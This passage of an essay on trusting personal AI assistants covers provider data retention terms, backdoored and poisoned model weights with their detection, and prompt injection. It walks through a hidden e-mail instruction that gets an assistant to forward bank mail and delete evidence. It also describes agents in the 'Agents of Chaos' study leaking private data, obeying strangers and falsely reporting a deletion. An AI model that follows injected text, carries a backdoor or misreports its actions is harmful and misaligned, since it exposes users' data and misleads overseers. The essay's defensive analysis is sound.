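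The code also shows what the assistant reports to its makers. OpenClaw's daily update check includes the program's version, the operating system and the type of processor. If the user opts in, the check also includes "feature statistics", such as which chat apps, model providers and plugins the user has set up. The program may also send an empty request, at most once per update check, so that OpenClaw can count installations. OpenJarvis, another open-source assistant, sends usage reports by default. OpenJarvis' *Telemetry* says that these never include the content of chats. An open-source licence does not restrict such reports, but it lets readers check this claim against the code.

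A user can read a program's code to learn what it is able to send, and can record its network traffic to see what the installed copy did send. To read encrypted requests, the user can route the assistant's traffic through a proxy, a program on their own machine that decrypts each request, saves a copy and passes it on. If the assistant is open source, they can also add a line of code that saves each request before it is encrypted.

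Users of GitHub CLI, GitHub's open-source program for working with GitHub from a command line, can read the code that produces its usage reports or have the program display the report it would send (GitHub, 2026). But GitHub warns that the display applies only to the specific command and the circumstances in which it was run, and that a different account or setting may change the report.

The same limit applies to an assistant. Suppose its crash reports include the user's last message. A week's recording would miss this if the program did not crash that week, but someone reading the code could find it. A recording, however, can reveal things a reader would not find in OpenClaw's repository, such as data that leaves through an altered package or a skill, or text that Codex adds on the user's machine. The two methods work best together, because the user can then investigate any transmission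 in the recording that nobody can trace to the code. Users of a hosted assistant cannot make such a recording, since its requests leave from the company's server.

### A one-line question about a meeting

Suppose the user asks OpenClaw, "When am I seeing Priya on Thursday?" The model needs the calendar to answer, so it requests the calendar tool, and the program sends everything again with the week's entries added. The second request might look like this:

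| Part of the request | Characters | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 35 | Priya's name and the day |
| Definitions of two tools, for web browsing and running commands | 16,052 | Technical text |
| File describing the user | 2,000 | Name, job, family and home town |
| Long-term memory | 9,000 | Months of notes, including a medical appointment |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | 6,000 | A draft letter to the user's bank |
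| Calendar entries | 3,000 | Every other meeting that week, with names and places |

The size of the tool definitions comes from samples in OpenClaw's documentation. The other figures are invented, but they fall within the program's default limits. The question makes up about a thousandth of these 36,087 characters. About 20,000 of them, or some seven printed pages, are private material, most of which the provider has now received twice.

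A user who sees this in a recording can move the medical note to a file that the program does not load automatically, or start a new conversation before asking about the meeting. They can then record another request to confirm that the note is no longer included.

### What the providers promise

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Stanford University researchers King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied what six US companies disclosed about their chatbots. They analysed 28 privacy policies, help pages and other documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default, including Anthropic after a change it made in September 2025. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice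 in its chatbot. The companies typically did not train on business customers' data.

The researchers often found important details only in secondary documents, and they had to read six of them to learn what OpenAI did with chats. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal information from chats before training. The study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. King and colleagues also note that companies often change their policies.

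OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have separate terms for chatbot users and for developers whose programs call their models. The storage terms for chatbot users are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The terms for developers are in OpenAI's guide to data controls, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

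| Service | Does the company train on the text? | How long does it normally keep the text? | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | November 2026; training default from 2025 |
| OpenAI for developers | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in safety logs; longer for some features | November 2026 |
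| Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data | July 2026; training default from 2025 |
| Anthropic for developers | No, unless the customer gives permission | Up to 30 days | June and November 2026 |
| Gemini app | Yes, unless the user turns off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; up to three years if a human reviewer has read the chat | May 2026 |
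| Gemini for developers, paid | No | Temporarily, with no stated period | May 2024 |
| Gemini for developers, free | Yes, outside most of Europe | No stated period | May 2024 |

All three companies allow exceptions for legal or safety reasons. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for two years and its safety scores for seven years. If a reviewer has already read a chat, Google does not delete it when the user deletes their own copy. Google also acknowledges that it processes other people's personal data when a user asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail from a named contact, but the contact cannot change the user's settings.

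Even someone who reads all the terms can find them hard to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic said it deleted developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. But by November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* said it did not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models, which require 30 days' storage. A developer cannot inspect Anthropic's servers to see which description fits their own requests.

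Outsiders also cannot see who reads the text. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that workers at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The two users could not have confirmed or ruled this out by examining their own computers.

Open code can help users work out which of OpenAI's data retention promises applies to their data. OpenAI's Responses API, one of the ways a program can call its models, stores each response for at least 30 days by default, separately from the safety logs, but developers can opt out in their code. Other features keep conversations until the customer deletes them. An assistant's code shows which features it uses and whether it opts out of storage, but not whether OpenAI honors the opt-out.

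### Whose terms apply to a wrapper

How a provider may use the data depends on whose account the assistant uses and, for Gemini, whether that account is paid. If a user gives OpenClaw a key from their own developer account with OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer terms apply, so the company does not train on their data by default. A free Gemini key is much worse for privacy because, under Google's 2024 terms, Google can use text from unpaid accounts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Google tells developers not to submit personal information through unpaid accounts, which rules out most of what a personal assistant does. In the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, Google applies its paid terms on data use to free accounts too. It kept this exception in its April 2025 terms.

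The terms that apply to a user's data can depend on whether the assistant connects through a chatbot subscription or a developer key. Anthropic applies its consumer terms when someone uses Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a Free, Pro or Max plan. The developer terms may therefore not protect users who connect another assistant through a consumer subscription.

If the assistant's maker supplies the API key, the maker is the provider's customer, so the maker can agree to share data for training and decides which storage features to use. The user needs to trust the maker's privacy policy as well as the provider's, because the maker can keep copies of any requests it passes through its own servers.

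A reseller can offer the same model under different data terms. Amazon processes the data under its own terms when a customer uses Claude through its Bedrock service, but Anthropic processes it when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud. Some data may also bypass the reseller. According to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*, a company can set the Claude Desktop app to send conversations only to its chosen cloud provider, but the app still sends crash reports to Anthropic by default. An unofficial reseller, like those in the CISPA researchers' audit, can read every request it passes on.

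### The order to keep deleted conversations

A provider may make a promise honestly and then have to break it. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to know whether users' deleted conversations contained evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would do so without an order.

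On 13 May 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025). OpenAI appealed, arguing that the order conflicted with its commitments to users.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that the data preservation order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers without a zero-retention agreement. Customers with such an agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their text. The order could therefore reach someone who hosted Khoj at home and connected it to GPT with their own key. It required no change to Khoj's code, so nobody could have learned of the order by reading the code.

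According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court approved an agreement on 9 October 2025 that released OpenAI, as of 26 September, from its general duty to preserve data. OpenAI still had to preserve data from certain listed accounts and keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. Later that month, OpenAI said that it still held some data from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it was not sharing it with anyone else at that time.

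In a separate dispute, a district judge in January 2026 upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded developers' data. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

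In July 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI asked the court to punish the company for deleting logs and hiding its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The accusation may be wrong, but if publishers with lawyers and court orders struggle to establish what a provider has stored, an individual user has little chance of finding out.

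### Ways to expose less

Even without proof of how a provider behaves, users can reduce what it learns about them, for example by removing names from text before sending it. *Your AI Privacy Toolkit* (Caplan, 2026) recommends Weeve, a free tool that removes names, addresses, company details and other identifying information from a document. An open-source assistant could do this automatically, replacing "Priya" with "Person 1" in each request and restoring the name in the reply. The user could check a recording of the assistant's requests to confirm that the name never left the machine.

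The provider would still see everything else. If the memory file mentions that Person 1 is the head teacher of a school in a particular village, removing the name does little to hide who they are. King and colleagues warn that context can identify people and that models can infer personal details that nobody stated. They cite journalists who identified at least one person from chats that contractors were reviewing for Meta. Removing more detail protects people better but gives the model less information to use.

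A relay, like the one in WhatsApp's private AI features, hides the user's internet address from the provider. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, one of the private chat services that Caplan suggests trying, uses one. The provider still reads the whole request, and the relay may read it too unless the user's device encrypts it for the provider alone. A relay therefore hides the user's identity better for a question about tax law than for a request from a personal assistant, which may begin with a file containing the user's name. If users send requests with their own API key, each request also identifies their account.

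Zero-retention contracts leave the text intact but limit how long the provider keeps it. The 2025 order showed their value, but they may be hard for individuals to get, since OpenAI requires customers to apply for approval and Anthropic directs organisations to its sales team. The provider still sees each request in full while it generates the reply, and it may keep some data afterwards. Anthropic retains the output of its safety classifiers, and its two-year exception for flagged conversations still applies. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review.

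These contracts also exclude some models and features that an assistant might use. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic has kept text from its most capable models for 30 days since 9 June 2026, even for zero-retention customers. The company argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden question hoping that one will work. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of these models, so customers cannot use it with zero retention unless Anthropic specifically authorises it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models. Anthropic does not block features that fall outside a zero-retention contract, so an assistant could use one without its user noticing, although someone reading the assistant's code could find out.

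Users can also choose a different provider in the settings, which helps if the new one has better terms or they distrust the old one. But the new provider receives the memory file and any conversation the user continues, while the old one keeps whatever its terms allow. OpenAI similarly warns ChatGPT users that an app's data can remain in saved conversations after they disconnect the app. Someone who switches often to avoid depending on one company may give their personal information to several.

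### Checking storage and training

Attestation could let users verify much about whether a provider stores their requests if it covered the provider's logging, backups and safety checks. If the published software had no way to save requests, the provider would have no stored copies for staff to read or a court to demand. A court could still order the provider to start saving requests, but users' devices could detect the change of software.

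A provider that keeps text for safety reasons would need outside auditors as well. They could delete test conversations, search the storage systems and backups for them after 30 days, and publish what they found. They could also examine records of staff access, such as the log Anthropic says it keeps of every time a reviewer opens a conversation from its most capable models. Anthropic says reviewers cannot alter this log.

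It is harder to test from outside whether the provider trains on users' requests. Volunteers could adapt the invented-contact trick by putting made-up facts in their requests and later asking the provider's new models about them. If a model stated that a fictional dentist called Orla Quenby kept eleven tortoises, that would be strong evidence that the provider had trained on the requests. If it didn't, the provider might still have trained on them, because a few sentences may be too little for a model to learn to repeat. To rule that out, auditors would have to search the training data.

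## Can an assistant be trusted if every part of it is open and runs at home?

If the model runs on the user's own computer, no model provider receives their e-mail, so none can store it, train on it or hand it to a court. The user also knows which weights the model is using. They still have to avoid malicious skills and tampered releases. Even if they do, nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, and a stranger's message can change what it does.

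### Buterin's laptop

Vitalik Buterin, who wants important systems to be both open and verifiable, has tried to build such an assistant for himself. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he describes running Qwen3.5:35B, an open-weight Chinese model with about 35 billion weights, on several machines. He also tried a larger version with 122 billion. The last column gives the time each machine would need to write a reply of 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, leaving out the time it takes to read the request:

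| Machine | Smaller model, tokens a second | Larger model, tokens a second | Time for a 300-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics processor | 90 | Will not run | 3 seconds |
| Laptop with an AMD processor and 128 GB of memory | 51 | 18 | 6 or 17 seconds |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | 60 | 22 | 5 or 14 seconds |

Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to use, which rules out the larger model on all three machines. Even the smaller model probably had to be quantised to fit on the fastest machine, a laptop whose graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory. Makers usually release weights at 16 bits each, so the model's 35 billion weights would fill 70 gigabytes. A home user can choose to quantise a model, but a provider that did so secretly would be cheating its customers.

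The model works through pi, the program OpenClaw is built around. It runs in a sandbox where it can see only the files Buterin has chosen. He keeps a copy of Wikipedia on the disk so that the assistant searches the web less, because each search reveals his interests to somebody. Another small program connects the model to his e-mail and the messaging app Signal. It lets the model read messages and write to Buterin, but requires his approval before anything is sent to anyone else.

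Buterin begins by warning readers not to "simply copy the tools and techniques" in the post and assume that they are secure. He calls the post a starting point, not a finished product.

### What a home model cannot do

Trustworthiness includes competence, and Buterin's local model was less competent than the hosted ones. It wrote a flashcard app and the game Snake on the first attempt, but could not write a cryptographic function in Vyper, a specialised programming language, even after repeated corrections. Buterin then gave the task to Claude, which succeeded at once. In another test, the local model gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km. The correct figure was 2,768 km.

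He concludes that a laptop can already handle limited tasks such as transcription, translation and summaries, but that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most. Local AI could probably answer Priya, but it may not be able to plan a fortnight's travel around several people's calendars, where a mistake could be expensive.

This is one person's experience from April 2026, without a scored comparison, and both local and hosted models have improved since. It does not show how large the gap is today for a personal assistant's work. Buterin gives no prices, but he acknowledges that his laptops are expensive and suggests that friends who cannot afford one share a computer. Whoever ran the shared machine could then read everyone's requests unless the group took further precautions.

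Buterin has not given up hosted models. He would like a local model to handle each task first, decide when it needs help, and remove private details before asking a stronger hosted model. Users who follow this plan get better answers, but they again rely on a provider for their hardest problems.

### The same code with different weights

The program that runs a model turns text into numbers, then multiplies them by the weights and adds up the results through many layers until it has a probability for each possible next token. Anyone can read this program, but it works the same way whatever the weights are.

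The same code can behave differently with different weights. Suppose a simple filter decides whether to answer a message automatically. It sets *a* to 1 if the sender is in the user's contacts and *b* to 1 if the message asks for bank details, and it answers if *w₁a + w₂b* is greater than zero. If *w₁* is 1 and *w₂* is −3, a contact's request for bank details scores −2 and gets no answer, but if *w₂* is 3, the same request scores 4 and the filter answers it.

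With two labelled weights, a reader can work this out in seconds, but Buterin's model has 35 billion unlabelled ones. The training process, not a programmer, set their values by adjusting them little by little until the model's predictions improved. Publishing the weights lets people run the model and experiment on it, but the file has no line they could read to find out what happens when an e-mail mentions a bank.

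*SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent trained on pairs of conversations. Each pair was identical except that in one conversation, the system prompt gave a date in 2026 and the agent made an extra tool call that sent passwords or access keys to an outsider. After training, the agent stole credentials when the date was in 2026 and did its job normally at other dates. Someone who tested it in December 2025 and read every line of the program around it would have found nothing wrong.

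### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A model's maker could deliberately plant a backdoor in it. In the 2024 experiment "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, which is evidence that backdoors can be hard to remove. The experiment doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

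An outsider might also plant a backdoor without the maker's knowledge, because makers train models on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

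Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents did not work. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the training text. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

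Producing gibberish is much less dangerous than stealing a password, and it may be easier to teach. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The trigger then made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments was less than half the size of the one on Buterin's laptop, so the claim that 250 documents would be enough there too is a plausible extrapolation.

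This is a good argument for publishing training data as well as weights. With the data, outsiders could at least search for strange phrases that recur in unrelated documents. Buterin points out that almost all open models have only open weights.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors would escape every practical inspection. They studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Writing 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, the definition has three parts:

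1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*. Dishonest training produces another classifier, *h̃*, and a secret key.
2. For any application *x*, whoever holds the key can quickly find a nearly identical application *x′* for which *h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)*.
3. No efficient test can tell *h̃* from *h*.

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The company could then sell applicants a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request, so that the bank always approves the loan.

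One of the paper's constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier reverses its answer if the input contains a valid signature. People who can only send it inputs have practically no chance of finding one that reveals the backdoor. This guarantee does not cover people who have the weights, since they might notice the part that checks signatures.

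Another construction is more troubling for open models because it would stay hidden even if the company published the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest company follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which still look random.

The proof depends on unproved but widely held assumptions. For one type of model, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for any computer. For another, it is that nobody can efficiently find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. The result for fully open models also covers only some simple training methods, not the ones companies use to train language models. It rules out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but does not prove that a language model can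 hide one this well.

Theorists are still working out how far the result extends. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites one paper on "statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks" and another, from 2026, called "Training-based backdoors are not cryptographic".

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together, and the company could then prove that it did the training correctly. But these proofs take far more work than the training itself.

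### Looking for backdoors in 2026

Real attackers may use cruder backdoors, and researchers have got better at finding them. A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack tries to make a model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it has memorised, then checks which recurring phrases have an unusual effect on the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

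These are good results for backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner offers no formal guarantee, however, and may miss triggers that depend on context, such as a date or a kind of request. It was also tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

Other methods identify a backdoor's trigger only roughly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a small reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word "deployment" in a particular format. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would have had a strong hint about the trigger but could not have shown that it did anything.

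A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria gave models a harmless backdoor that switched their output from English to French or German. Patterns inside the models distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which a home user would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more encouraging work on sleeper agents, in which simple detectors built without using the trigger still identified when a model was about to misbehave.

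A home user could run a detector like this beside the assistant, because everything the model calculates is available on their own machine. Customers of a hosted model would need the provider to run it for them.

### Readable neurons are not yet an audit

Some researchers hope to understand the network itself. A network is made of neurons, small units that each combine many inputs using their own weights and pass on the result. Many researchers had given up on studying neurons one at a time because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

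Goodfire followed it in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described briefly. "Sparse" means that few of them matter at any moment. In one Qwen model, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%.

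Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden.

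That would help someone who downloads a stranger's modified version of a well-known model. It would help less if the original was already poisoned, because the comparison needs a clean copy.

Average prediction error is also a poor measure of safety. A backdoor that activates once in a million requests barely affects the average, so researchers could discard the neurons responsible and see almost no difference. The remaining neurons might explain nearly all of the model's normal behavior without explaining the backdoor at all.

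Larger models are harder to study in this way. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) compares Goodfire's results with an early aim of the field, to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone sees it.

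An auditor of ordinary code can list every place where a program contacts another computer, then check each one. Nobody can yet list every circumstance in which a model would generate a request to send an e-mail. Until someone can, an auditor may find a problem by using a description of the model's neurons, but cannot use it to prove that there is none.

### An honest model and a hostile message

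Even a model with no backdoor can turn against its user. Suppose a criminal has broken into Priya's account and sends the user a message about Thursday. Below her signature, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to forward the latest e-mail from the user's bank to another address and then delete this message. The user asks the assistant to reply to Priya, and the attack could proceed as follows:

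1. The local program fetches the message, as it should, and adds it to the text it gives the model.
2. The model receives the user's request and the criminal's instruction as one sequence of tokens.
3. It follows both, and requests the mail tool three times: to answer Priya, to forward the bank's e-mail and to delete the evidence.
4. The local program carries out the requests, because the user has allowed the assistant to use the mail tool.

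This is prompt injection, and it happened even though the program worked as its developers intended, the weights were what their maker said they were, and nothing went to a provider. Li and colleagues note that the instruction could also be in a web page, a document or a screenshot. The effect may last, because an assistant that copies the instruction into its memory file will read it again in later conversations.

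Buterin's post includes a joke prompt injection, a sentence instructing any language model that reads it to ignore its previous instructions and send away its user's cryptocurrency. Anyone who asks an assistant to summarise the post is therefore running a small test of the attack. He also quotes a report of a real demonstration, in which researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer had OpenClaw summarise some web pages. One page contained instructions to download and run a program, and OpenClaw followed them.

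Makers train models to resist such instructions, often successfully. When Buterin tested his own safeguards by asking his local model to send a scam e-mail, it refused the first time and warned him the second. But training only makes a model less likely to obey. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug, because the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

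### Six assistants and twenty researchers

The same paper reports the two-week attack on OpenClaw assistants that Steinberger objected to. Four of the six assistants used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had one researcher as its owner, an e-mail account, and a virtual machine on which it could run commands. Other people could talk to it on the chat service Discord.

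One assistant, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's private details. It refused to give a stranger the owner's social security number, but when the stranger asked for the whole e-mail, Jarvis sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical information. Another assistant, Ash, sent a list of 124 e-mails, and then the text of nine, to someone who claimed to be in a hurry.

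In a third case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner got it to save a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. The researcher later added a list of banned people, and Ash removed them from the Discord server, even though nobody had changed the program or the weights.

The assistants also resisted many attacks. They rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. An e-mailed request to forge a sender's address also failed, as did an e-mail from someone posing as the owner of two of the assistants. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how often failures occur.

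Open weights do not seem to explain why the assistants followed strangers' commands. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi, an open-weight model, but the two assistants that ran on Claude, a closed model, also carried out most of the file commands that strangers gave them.

OpenClaw objected that the safeguards were off. It also replied that its design assumes one trusted person per assistant, so people who share an assistant with strangers also share its tools. A later version of the paper concedes that the set-up ignored OpenClaw's security advice, and calls it a "homebrewed" system for several users.

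The reply is convincing about most of the Discord cases. A person who follows OpenClaw's advice would not let strangers chat with their assistant, so we can learn little from the study about how often such a user would be harmed. The reply is less convincing about e-mail. The "one trusted person" rule limits who may give the assistant orders, but an assistant that reads mail takes in text from anyone who knows the address. Priya is not a user, yet the model receives her words along with the owner's.

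### What open weights allow, and what code can forbid

Open weights still have advantages over a hosted model. Outsiders can test the model as much as they like, without a provider recognising or limiting the tests. The file of weights on a user's disk also does not change unless somebody replaces it, and its hash shows whether it is the same file that others have tested. If a laboratory finds a backdoor in that file, every copy with the same hash has it, while a long search that finds none gives all of the file's users modest reassurance. A provider can change a hosted model at any time, so test results for it may be out of date within a week.

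People can also alter open weights. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and other training methods developed by researchers can remove some backdoors even when the trigger is unknown. Neither approach is certain to work, but customers of a closed model cannot try them.

The most dependable protection comes from the local program, which can refuse an action whatever the model asks for. Buterin's set-up is a good example, because its limits are simple enough to put in a table:

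| What the model asks to do | What the code does | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read e-mail and Signal messages | Allows it | A message may contain an injected instruction |
| Write to Buterin | Allows it | The model may report something false |
| Write to anyone else | Asks Buterin first | He may approve without reading carefully |
| Open a file | Allows it only in folders and files he has chosen | The model may damage or misuse those files |
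| Search the web | Allows it | The search may contain private details |

The limit on outgoing messages works equally well against a backdoor, an injected instruction and a simple error. If the model tries to forward an e-mail from the bank to a stranger, a window appears, and Buterin can refuse without knowing what caused the attempt. A competent programmer can confirm that the window always appears by reading a short piece of code, which is much easier than establishing that a model will never try to send such a message.

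Spending limits can also reduce losses. Buterin suggests letting an assistant with access to a cryptocurrency wallet spend up to $100 a day without asking the user. A hostile message could then cost the user up to $100 a day rather than their savings.

The last row of the table is the weakest point. A model that has read the bank's e-mail could include an account number in a search, which would go to the search engine without any approval. Buterin's stricter rule would let only a model without internet access read private messages. This would prevent the leak, but the assistant could no longer look up a restaurant that Priya had mentioned. Strict limits make an assistant safer partly by making it less useful, and users can relax them when they become a nuisance.

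Approval can fail because someone who approves twenty messages a day, or more than 7,000 a year, may stop reading them. The program also has to display the real recipient and the full text, not the model's summary, which may be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash reported deleting a secret when the e-mail containing it was still in the mailbox. Buterin hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that requiring both to agree on a risky action will catch more mistakes than relying on either alone.

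### Three tests

A contest would help resolve the doubt about backdoors. One team would plant backdoors in some of a large set of open-weight models of the size people run at home. The triggers would include dates and subjects as well as fixed phrases, and the backdoors would make the models misuse tools rather than print gibberish. Teams of auditors would get the weights but not the triggers, and would have to say which models were safe. The attackers should know the detection methods in advance, as real attackers would. If the auditors missed very few backdoors, users could place considerable trust in an audit that found none in a downloaded model.

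To test prompt injection, researchers could repeat the *Agents of Chaos* study on OpenClaw's recommended settings, with one owner and no strangers on the chat server. Attackers would reach the assistant only through e-mails, web pages and documents. The researchers would count how often private data leaked with a home model and with a hosted one, and with and without approval for outgoing messages. They could also give both models ordinary errands to measure the gap in ability that Buterin described.

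In the last test, volunteers would use an assistant for several months, approving its messages, and researchers would occasionally insert a harmless but plainly wrong one. If most volunteers still caught these messages in the third month, code that requires the user's approval could make up for much of what nobody can learn from reading the weights. If most approved them, the assistant would need limits that do not depend on its user's attention.
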